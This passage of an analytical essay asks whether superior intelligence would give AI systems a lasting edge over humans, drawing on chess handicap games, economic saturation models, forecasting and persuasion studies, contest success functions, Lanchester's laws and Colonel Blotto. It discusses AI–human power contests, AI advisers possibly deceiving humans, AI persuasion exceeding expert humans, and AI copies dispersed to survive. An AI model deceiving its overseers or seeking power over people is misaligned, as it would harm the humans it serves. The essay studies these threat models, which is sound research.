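The results are very different when only one side has the engine. Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that learned chess by AlphaZero's method, and volunteers have adapted it to play with a handicap. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman described a public challenge in which the engine started each game without its queen and its human opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games.

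In these blitz games, each player at first had about three minutes for the whole game. The engine scored over 86% in the first 300. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at this slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. The next best result was a 25 to 32 loss.

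Kaufman calls Leela's starting position resignable. A perfect opponent would have won every game, but human masters made enough mistakes that Leela could still win, often by keeping the position closed until they gave material back. When the masters did win, they usually needed more than 70 moves.

The short time limits helped the engine a lot. Kaufman expects its results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes an event in November 2025 at which people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine still played at blitz speed. In the 31 games it began without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, well below grandmaster level, and it performed like a player rated 2321. With the same handicap, it had performed at 2909 in blitz against some of the world's top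 50 grandmasters. Giving people more time therefore lowered its performance rating by nearly 600 points, but nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

Extra skill becomes worthless only when both sides are close to perfect play and the starting position is balanced. Both conditions seem to hold roughly in the finals of correspondence chess. In the handicap games, the human side was so far from perfect play that even a large head start wasn't enough. The limit of perfect play restricts how much the stronger side can gain by improving further, but it doesn't make the weaker side any better. Whether conflicts outside games have such a limit is a separate question.

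A win rate can also level off when one side is completely dominant. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that playing strength may grow without limit in some games, but a win rate can't exceed 100%. The paper notes that any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion. Further progress in engines therefore barely changes the results of matches against humans, but only because the humans already lose. Humans do better if they can use the phone themselves. Kaufman refused the prize to anyone suspected of engine help, and even a novice with a good engine could probably have won it.

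## Whether extra intelligence stops paying outside games

Outside games there is usually no perfect player for comparison, so a ceiling on skill is much harder to detect. There are still reasons to expect one. Carrying out plans takes machines and materials, and the future may be too noisy for anyone to predict much better than skilled people already do. Intelligence itself may also have an upper limit that humans are fairly close to. Forecasting and persuasion contests now provide some evidence, although they compare AI with people, not with a known maximum.

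### When physical inputs are the bottleneck

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into intelligence work, which a person or program can do remotely, and physical work, which needs a body or machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical. Total output $Y$ depends on the physical input $P$ and the intelligence input $I$:

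$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the physical input. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other and determines the exponent, $\rho = 1 - 1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes.

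With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/P + 1/I}$$

If both inputs are 1, output is also 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and even unlimited intelligence can't raise it above 2, because $1/I$ never falls below zero. Kording and Marinescu's example is education, where AI could improve the teaching materials but a teacher still has to use them in a classroom. The table compares this case with their scenario for substitutes, which has an elasticity of 1.33. Both cases give the inputs equal weight and hold the physical input at 1.

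| Intelligence input | Output if complements | Output if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 915 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

For complements, the ceiling is $\tau^{1/\rho}P$, so it depends heavily on the physical weight $\tau$. Kording and Marinescu's main scenario has a physical weight of 0.2 and an elasticity of 0.6, so the ceiling is about 11 times the physical input. They chose that weight to illustrate a pattern in wages. They took the elasticity from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, because no one has measured it directly for physical and intelligence inputs. The formula therefore explains how saturation could happen, but we can't use it to determine whether intelligence would double output or multiply it by eleven before returns run out.

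The evidence for diminishing returns is suggestive at best. Research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year, and even at its peak, information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing brought only gradual improvements in health. In a 2024 survey of American adults, the time saved by generative AI came to 1.4% across all respondents. But chatbots from 2024 are a poor guide to agents that can finish a day's work on their own, and a worse guide to mature AI. Research productivity may also be falling only because the easy discoveries have already been made.

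The main objection is that the physical input doesn't have to stay fixed. People and AI systems can build more machines and design better ones. A fuller version of the formula multiplies $P$ by a productivity factor, which Kording and Marinescu hold at 1. Better designs raise this factor and therefore the ceiling. At technological maturity, however, almost no better designs remain, so holding the factor constant becomes much more reasonable. A party that wants more output then needs more matter and energy, and the gap depends increasingly on who owns them.

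Saturation can freeze the gap or nearly close it, depending on whether the weaker side also improves. Suppose two parties each have a physical input of 1, and the inputs are complements as in the table. If the human side has an intelligence input of 1 and the AI side has 100, the AI side produces 1.98 times as much, and improving the AI further can't raise that ratio above 2. But if the human side uses its own tools to reach 100 while the AI side reaches 10,000, the AI side's lead in output shrinks to 1%. If the inputs were substitutes, the same hundredfold advantage in intelligence would give the AI side nearly 50 times the output.

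### The limits of prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect randomness to limit what intelligence can do. In a passage quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in his newsletter Noahpinion, they argue that people are already close to the "irreducible error" in many areas, meaning the error that even the best possible forecaster would make because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

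The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea precise. If a forecaster gives an event a probability $f$, the score is the square of the difference between $f$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on skill. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. A large difference in skill can therefore produce a tiny difference in score and still be worth a lot of money. If a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens sells for 60 cents, the perfect forecaster can expect a 17% profit from buying it.

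The "true chance" here means the best estimate that anyone could make from the available information, so better measurements can reduce the irreducible error. In a chaotic system, though, they don't help for long. Smith explains that even the tiniest error in measuring the present grows into a huge one when someone projects it forward. If the error doubles every $d$ days, a measurement that is $m$ times more precise extends a useful forecast by

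$$d \log_2 m$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, a thousandfold improvement buys about 20 more days, and a millionfold improvement buys about 40.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply this reasoning to strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people in fields such as engineering, but they expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer. Weather forecasters can beat simple rules of thumb by a wide margin over a few days but lose this advantage at longer ranges. Companies and countries involve many people who are hard to predict, so Barak and Edelman doubt that an elaborate ten-year plan would beat a sensible simple one. In the terms used here, they compare parties rather than minds. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

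Barak and Edelman argue that if raw intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, companies would pick their leaders from the very top of the range. They cite the scores of Swedish men on army cognitive tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above but earned only a third as much. But the same data show chief executives' scores rising with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at firms with 10–24 employees. This would be expected if intelligence helped, though larger firms may simply attract cleverer applicants. The data also cover only the narrow range of human ability, within which other traits could easily outweigh intelligence. The same might not be true of a system far outside that range.

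*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but finds no reason to think humans are near them. In one long study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, which made the task look impossible. His later Good Judgment Project asked volunteers about events mostly less than a year away. The exceptionally good ones, called "superforecasters", outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, and were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. So ordinary people, and even professionals, had been well short of the limit on such questions, though it is harder to say whether the superforecasters were near it.

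### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty and gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for an uninformed guess.

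The gap closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. On an early leaderboard that uses only the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

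The human side of this comparison is out of date, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

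Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), its most recent report, published on December 1, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

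The evidence so far is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly passed them. This tie would occur if both had reached the irreducible error, but also if AI happened to be passing the human level in 2026 on its way to something better. Researchers can't tell which from the tie alone, because forecasting has no equivalent of the perfect solver they used for Connect Four.

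Some evidence suggests that human and AI forecasters are both close to matching the accuracy of market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions can see the current market price, and *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that none of the hundreds of forecasters it tested reliably beat that price. A high score on those questions may therefore show little more than good judgment about when to copy the price. But the market price isn't necessarily the best possible forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A single success could be luck, but repeated profits on that scale would mean that a skilled forecaster can do considerably better than market prices.

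Other kinds of forecasting seem further from any limit. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the experts he spoke to think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Top human and AI forecasters also underestimate the speed of AI progress year after year. Irreducible error should make forecasts miss in both directions, so a better forecaster could probably correct a mistake that keeps going the same way.

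Alexander also describes a way to separate skill from luck. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can repeatedly return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them observe the whole range of possible outcomes, whereas real history has only one. At least in the game, they could in principle calculate the irreducible error and see how close each forecaster gets to it.

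### AI against expert persuaders

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested persuasion on adults in 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

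The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

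AI also did better when persuasion cost people money. Canvassers from a fundraising firm and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence a person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that skilled people are already near the limit of what is possible in text conversations. They are a weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about people acting against their own interests. Giving away a few pence is only a mild case of that, and many donors were presumably glad to do it.

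The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the factual claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

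Even this advantage has diminishing returns. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and tripling them from 12 to 37 added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take more than 110 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. Few people could read that many, so attention would be the bottleneck, much as physical inputs are in Kording and Marinescu's formula. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

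A campaign whose staff used the same AI could presumably match it, so the gap between competing sides could be smaller than the gap between humans and AI. But the audience is still human, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. An arms race between equally good persuaders could therefore leave their audience no better protected.

### Chollet's upper bound

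François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has proposed a more general limit. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimal value. In earlier work, he defined it as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks. He compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Polishing a rough ball helps a lot at first, but hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Chollet accepts that smart people are not quite at the limit individually. He also accepts that machines can be faster and have better memories, but says people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

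An upper bound matters only if humans are close to it. If people already extract 80% of the useful information from their experience, a perfect mind could extract only 1.25 times as much. If they extract 1%, it could extract a hundred times as much. Chollet gives no measurement of how close people are to the bound, and the distance probably varies between tasks. Smith suggests that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart, normal person when recommending a film. There may be little room to improve on human judgement about films and a great deal of room in mathematics.

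Smith takes the conjecture seriously but thinks AI could transform the economy even if it is true. People can copy AI systems as fast as they can build hardware. AI can also collect the small tricks that thousands of factory workers know but have never written down. He also suggests that some parts of the world may follow "cloud laws", patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Language seems to be an example, since AI mastered it after linguists had spent decades looking for simple rules. If there are many such laws, Smith says, Chollet is wrong to think groups of people with ordinary computing tools could keep up, because they can't pass these patterns to one another.

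The strongest replies to the general idea of a bound are older than Chollet's posts. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, answers the argument that hard problems would stop AI from getting far ahead. Branwen accepts that returns diminish. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human 86 billion, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. But he notes that humans still went to the Moon and drove many species to extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, made a related argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He pointed out that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each major improvement in our ancestors' intelligence. We would expect it to have needed that if they had been approaching a limit.

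Branwen also argues that small advantages add up. He calculates that a chess engine with an expected score of 94% a game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Smaller advantages have just as strong an effect over enough contests. A side that wins 55% of independent contests has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 of them, and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. An investor who earns an extra 1% a year ends up with 2.7 times as much after a century.

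This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a small advantage is harmless, but it doesn't show that an advantage will exist. If two perfect players draw every game, they will also draw a match of a thousand games. Even where a small advantage exists, it accumulates only if the contests recur and the winner can keep the gains. A treaty that returned each side to its original share every year would prevent much of this accumulation.

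One of Branwen's examples, the travelling salesman problem, supports both sides. The aim is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that even a perfect mind could shorten by at most 0.0474%. But Branwen points out that saving the last 1–2% can be a major advantage to a shipping company with thin profit margins. So even when a task has little room left for improvement, that room can be enough to decide which companies stay in business.

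### What changes at maturity

Before maturity, a smarter side can win by inventing something its opponent has never considered. The opponent may use existing technology perfectly and still lose to a new weapon, as a chess player would lose to someone who could add new pieces to the board. This is probably the greatest advantage of superior intelligence during rapid progress. Barak and Edelman's argument about long-range plans doesn't rule it out, because an invention can work immediately even if its inventor can't predict the next ten years.

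At technological maturity, the list of possible technologies is nearly complete. If both sides have access to it, each can prepare for almost everything the other could build. The world then becomes more like a game with known rules, and extra intelligence is more likely to stop helping. But knowing the rules doesn't guarantee good play. Hex has simple rules, yet learning to play it perfectly on a large board would take enormous computation. A real conflict would allow far more combinations of moves, so the smarter side could keep finding better ones long after the last new technology was invented.

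Hidden information doesn't necessarily remove the ceiling either. In a two-player game with a finite number of moves, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player always has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, and it holds for games with hidden cards, such as two-player poker. The strategy usually includes random choices, so even a brilliant opponent can't work out the player's next move. The guarantee fails with three or more players, because two of them can combine against the third. It is also much less useful when both sides could gain from a deal, as humans and AI systems often could, because avoiding the worst outcome is then only part of the aim.

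Deception is harder to deal with, because a party could know every possible weapon and still not know which ones its rival has built or where they are. Humans may also depend on AI advisers to interpret what they see, and they could know every possible technology without knowing whether those advisers are being honest.

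## How power grows with compute and matter

Suppose humans and AI systems both have every mature technology and use it equally well. Each side then gets the same output from a kilowatt of power or a tonne of matter, so they differ only in how much of each they hold. A side with ten times the resources can build ten times as many machines, but it won't necessarily win ten times as often.

### From resources to the chance of winning

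A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning from the resources each commits. The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known one to study lobbying. If the two sides commit $x$ and $y$, the first side's chance is

$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

The odds of winning are therefore $(x/y)^m$. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) applies the idea to wars, elections, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. He notes that $p$ can also stand for a share of the prize if the sides can divide it.

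The AlphaZero experiments on board games lead to the same formula. Below perfect play, a player's strength is a power of its training compute, and its expected score is its share of the two players' combined strength. This share is Tullock's $p$, with $x$ and $y$ as the two amounts of compute. A tenfold compute advantage gives an expected score of 95% in Hex, where the exponent is about 1.3, and 78% in Connect Four and Pentago, where it is 0.55.

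Neumann and Gros also infer an exponent of roughly 0.5 from another team's study of simulated humanoids playing football, although in that study strength grew with the amount of practice, not compute. Players can also use extra compute during the game. In Hex, Jones found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used to choose moves.

All these exponents come from games, but there is a reason to expect similar formulas elsewhere. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a contest that works like the random draws Jones compared with Hex, except that more effort produces more attempts. If one side makes 200 attempts at a battle plan and the other makes 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the best, so the first side has the best plan two thirds of the time. This gives an exponent of 1. The exponent would be higher if doubling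 a side's resources more than doubled its attempts, and lower if many of the extra attempts repeated old ideas. Nobody has shown that real conflicts work this way.

### What the exponent decides

If the exponent is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. Above 1, power is more unequal than resources, and below 1 it is less unequal. The difference matters most to a very small party:

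| Weaker side's share of resources | Its chance if $m = 0.5$ | If $m = 1$ | If $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The formula uses the resources each side commits, which may be much less than it owns. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, explain that poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The richer side therefore pulls further ahead only if the exponent, which measures how decisive the contest is, is high enough.

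Hirshleifer's main objection to Tullock's formula is that a side committing nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all. He proposes an alternative in which the difference between the two sides' resources matters instead of the ratio:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(y-x)}}$$

Here $k$ determines how much each extra unit counts. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay effective, while the difference formula suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information or a victor who gets tired. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units and the second commits nothing but still keeps about 7% of the prize.

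The choice of formula matters if both sides keep growing after maturity. Under the difference formula with $k = 0.04$, a side with 110 units has a 60% chance against one with 100. If both grow tenfold, to 1,100 and 1,000, its chance rises to 98%, whereas under the ratio formula its chance wouldn't change. So even if the ratio between the two sides stays frozen, the weaker side could end up with almost no chance, provided $k$ stays the same as the stakes grow, and there is no evidence on whether it would.

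### When winners reinvest

Advantages can compound if the prize is more resources. Suppose new units of energy or matter become available one at a time, and each side's chance of getting the next one follows Tullock's formula. Mathematicians call this a balls-in-bins process with feedback. If one side starts with 60 units out of 100, and we ignore luck, its share changes as follows:

| Total units held by both sides | Leader's share if $m = 0.5$ | If $m = 1$ | If $m = 2$ |
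|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 60% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 60% | 99% |

With an exponent of 2, the smaller side never gets beyond 120 units, however large the total becomes.

Luck changes the details but not the general pattern. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* summarizes the known results: with an exponent above 1, one side eventually holds all but a negligible fraction; below 1, the shares even out; and at exactly 1, they settle at a random split. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, shows that if the exponent is above 1 and there are already many units, a side with more than half will very probably keep at least about that share. Early luck can therefore decide which side dominates, but later luck rarely changes the outcome. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* adds that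 with an exponent between 0.5 and 1, one side eventually takes a permanent lead, even as the shares become almost equal.

The winner may instead take what the loser staked. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a simulation of 10,000 players on a grid. If one player stakes 60 units and another stakes 40, the first gains 9 units on average with an exponent of 2, breaks even with an exponent of 1 and loses 5 with an exponent of 0.5. Even with an exponent of 1, if both players repeatedly stake the same fraction of their wealth, one of them ends up with nearly everything. The chance that this is the richer player equals that player's starting share of their combined wealth.

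Several economic models also predict that power will concentrate. Hirshleifer's later paper, *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), concludes that rivals can coexist without a ruler only if the exponent is low enough and everyone has enough income to survive. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2011) finds that power tends towards a single dominant state when outsiders have little influence. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models people or groups who invest in power and pass it on to their successors. Close rivals spur each other to invest, but those who fall far behind become discouraged. Equality can last in a small society, but it always becomes unstable once there are enough competitors.

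The balls-in-bins results are theorems, but it is conjecture that real contests between humans and AI would follow the formula with a constant exponent. Papazyan's model uses Hirshleifer's difference formula instead of Tullock's, so the prediction that power will concentrate doesn't depend entirely on one equation.

### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled what happens during a battle in 1916. Suppose two forces have $A$ and $B$ units, and each unit can aim at any enemy. If each unit of the first force destroys $a$ enemies a minute and each unit of the second destroys $b$, then

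$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

It follows that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law.

Suppose 100 drones fight 60 equally good ones. Since $100^2 - 60^2 = 80^2$, the larger force destroys all 60 and has 80 left. It loses only 20 because it starts with more shooters and its advantage grows as the enemy's fire weakens. Each of the 60 drones would have to be 2.8 times as effective to fight the larger force to a draw.

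A party with more machines could lose if distance or poor planning kept them apart. If the larger side sends its 100 drones in separate groups of 34, 33 and 33, the smaller side's 60 can defeat each group in turn and finish with about 16 left.

Lanchester's linear law applies when units fire blindly into an area, so that losses also depend on how many targets are there, or when the terrain forces units to fight one at a time. Under this law, $aA - bB$ stays constant, and the 100 drones win with 40 left. The smaller force's units would need to be only 1.7 times as effective to draw.

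Hirshleifer points out that under these laws the larger force, after adjusting for quality, always wins, as it would in Tullock's formula with an infinite exponent. The square law therefore differs from Tullock's formula with an exponent of 2, which would give the 60 drones about a 26% chance.

### What battles show

Researchers have estimated the exponent for real battles, but the results vary widely. Fitting Tullock's formula to 315 European battles of the seventeenth century, with the number of soldiers as the resource, gives an exponent of about 0.7. With that exponent, an army that outnumbers its opponent two to one wins 62% of the time. For 188 battles of the Second World War, using the ratio of the two sides' combat power, the exponent is about 3.4, and a twofold advantage wins 91% of the time. The two exponents aren't directly comparable because the estimates use different measures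 of strength. Jia and Skaperdas say there is still very little research of this kind.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973. According to Jia and Skaperdas's summary, attackers outnumbered defenders by 2.2 to 1 on average. Raising that ratio to about 3.2 added roughly five percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. Better leadership added 45 points, while better technology had no detectable effect. Historians rated leadership after they knew who had won, which may have exaggerated its importance. If both sides had equally good AI commanders, troop numbers would presumably explain more of the outcome.

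The evidence for Lanchester's laws is mixed. A 1954 study found that the square law fitted the American capture of Iwo Jima. But according to The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, the defence scholar Stephen Biddle thinks nobody has found general empirical support for Lanchester's theory.

National resources are an even less reliable guide to who will win. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of military capabilities predicts the outcomes of disputes between states barely better than guessing. They then used machine learning to build a much better measure from the same data. Material strength therefore does help predict outcomes, but a single ratio misses most of the useful information. *Deficiency of Disparity* argues from cases such as the Russo-Japanese War and the war in Afghanistan that doctrine, readiness and the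 ability to move forces to the battlefield also matter. Mature technology might make the two sides more alike in doctrine and readiness, but it wouldn't remove differences in location.

### Colonel Blotto and contests on many fronts

In the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several fronts. Whoever sends more to a front wins it. Suppose there are ten fronts and the stronger side has 100 units. It can choose a random number between 0 and 20 for each front, coordinating the choices so that they add up to 100. Each unit the weaker side sends to a front, up to 20, then raises its chance of winning there by one twentieth. If it has 50 units, it wins 2.5 fronts on average.

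More generally, a weaker side with $Y$ units facing a stronger side with $X$ units wins $Y/2X$ of the fronts on average, as long as there are enough fronts and the sides are not too unequal. With half as many units, it wins a quarter of the fronts, between the third that Tullock's formula gives with an exponent of 1 and the fifth it gives with an exponent of 2. If the stronger side has more than ten times as many units, it can send more to every one of the ten fronts than the weaker side has in total, so the weaker side wins nothing.

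The weaker side's winnings depend entirely on secrecy. If the stronger side could see where the 50 units were going, it could outnumber them on every front with units left over. Better surveillance could therefore make a resource advantage much more decisive, even if neither side gained any resources.

### Advantages of defence

Defenders often have an advantage over equally strong attackers. Jia and Skaperdas account for this by giving each side a weight in the formula. If the defender's weight is $D$ times the attacker's, the attacker's odds become

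$$\frac{(x/y)^m}{D}$$

and the attacker needs $D^{1/m}$ times the defender's resources for an even chance. With a tenfold defensive advantage, that means 100 times the resources if the exponent is 0.5, ten times if it is 1 and only 3.2 times if it is 2. A fixed advantage can therefore protect a much smaller party when the exponent is low, but not forever if the attacker's share keeps growing.

A military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. According to The Dupuy Institute, Biddle found no empirical support for this. We know even less about the balance between attacker and defender at technological maturity, because it would depend on weapons and defences that don't exist yet.

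A strong defence could also help both sides by making weapons less necessary. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that decide how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, their welfare first falls but eventually rises again.

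Stalemates also help the weaker side survive. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula in which neither side wins if their performances are too close to tell apart. A side with resources $x$ beats an opponent with resources $y$ with probability $x^m/(x^m + cy^m)$, where a larger $c$ makes draws more common. If $m$ is 1 and $c$ is 3, a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources wins 3% of the time and draws 20% of the time.

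### Threats that need few resources

A party that can't win may still be able to do unacceptable damage. For example, a country with a small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger country if a few warheads would probably get through. The size of each side's economy then matters much less than whether the defence can stop every attack.

A variant of the Blotto game shows how hard defense can be, even with twice the attacker's resources. Suppose the defender has 100 units and must hold all ten fronts, while the attacker has 50 and needs to break through on only one. The defender can place 50 units on at most two fronts, so an attacker that sends everything to a front chosen at random breaks through at least 80% of the time. To be sure of holding every front, the defender would need 50 units on each, or ten times the attacker's force.

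Mature technology might include cheap weapons that no defence could reliably stop, though this is conjecture. A small hostile group with such weapons might find it easier to threaten humanity than to threaten a well-dispersed AI system, because biological humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while an AI system could keep copies of itself in many distant places.

### The cost of coordinating large forces

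Larger forces can also waste more of their strength. PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarises work by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, who argue that coalition members may leave the effort to their partners, so a coalition's strength is not simply the sum of its members' strengths. In *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, Hausken finds that as groups get larger, fighting within them increases relative to fighting between them.

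If coordination problems mean that $x$ units fight only as well as $x^b$ perfectly coordinated ones, the exponent in Tullock's formula becomes $bm$, which can be below 1 even when $m$ is above 1. For example, with the Hex exponent of 1.3 as $m$ and a $b$ of 0.7, it is 0.91. Reinvested winnings would then slowly even out the two sides' shares instead of concentrating them.

No one has measured $b$ for large groups of AI systems. Copies with the same goals might have little reason to leave the work to one another, which would give them an advantage over a human coalition of the same size. They would still face signal delays if they were far apart, and a flaw in one copy could let an enemy defeat them all.

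## Who holds the resources and whether shares stay constant

If resources largely decide power once both sides have the same technology, humans need to keep their share of resources. They start far ahead because the law generally doesn't let AI systems own property, so people own the world's AI hardware, land and factories, either directly or through companies and governments. An AI side that acquired a small share of these resources could overtake humans only by taking more or by growing faster. One influential argument implies that it shouldn't be able to grow faster, because humans could copy whatever it did.

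### The strategy-stealing assumption

The argument takes its name from a proof about games such as Hex. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as though moving second, since an extra piece is never a disadvantage in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Hex has no draws, so the first player must have a winning strategy.

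Jessica Taylor applied a similar idea to contests for power in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, every player chooses an action and gets a share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. Each share depends on everyone's actions, and the rules are symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

Suppose 100 players compete for a prize. One is an AI and the other 99 are humans working together. The AI chooses its action by some method, which may include chance. If each human independently uses the same method, all 100 players are in the same position and each can expect 1% of the prize, so the humans can expect 99% between them. If the AI side has ten players and coordinates them, the other 90 can form nine teams of ten and coordinate each team the same way. In general, for any whole number $k$ above 1, a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of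 the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize.

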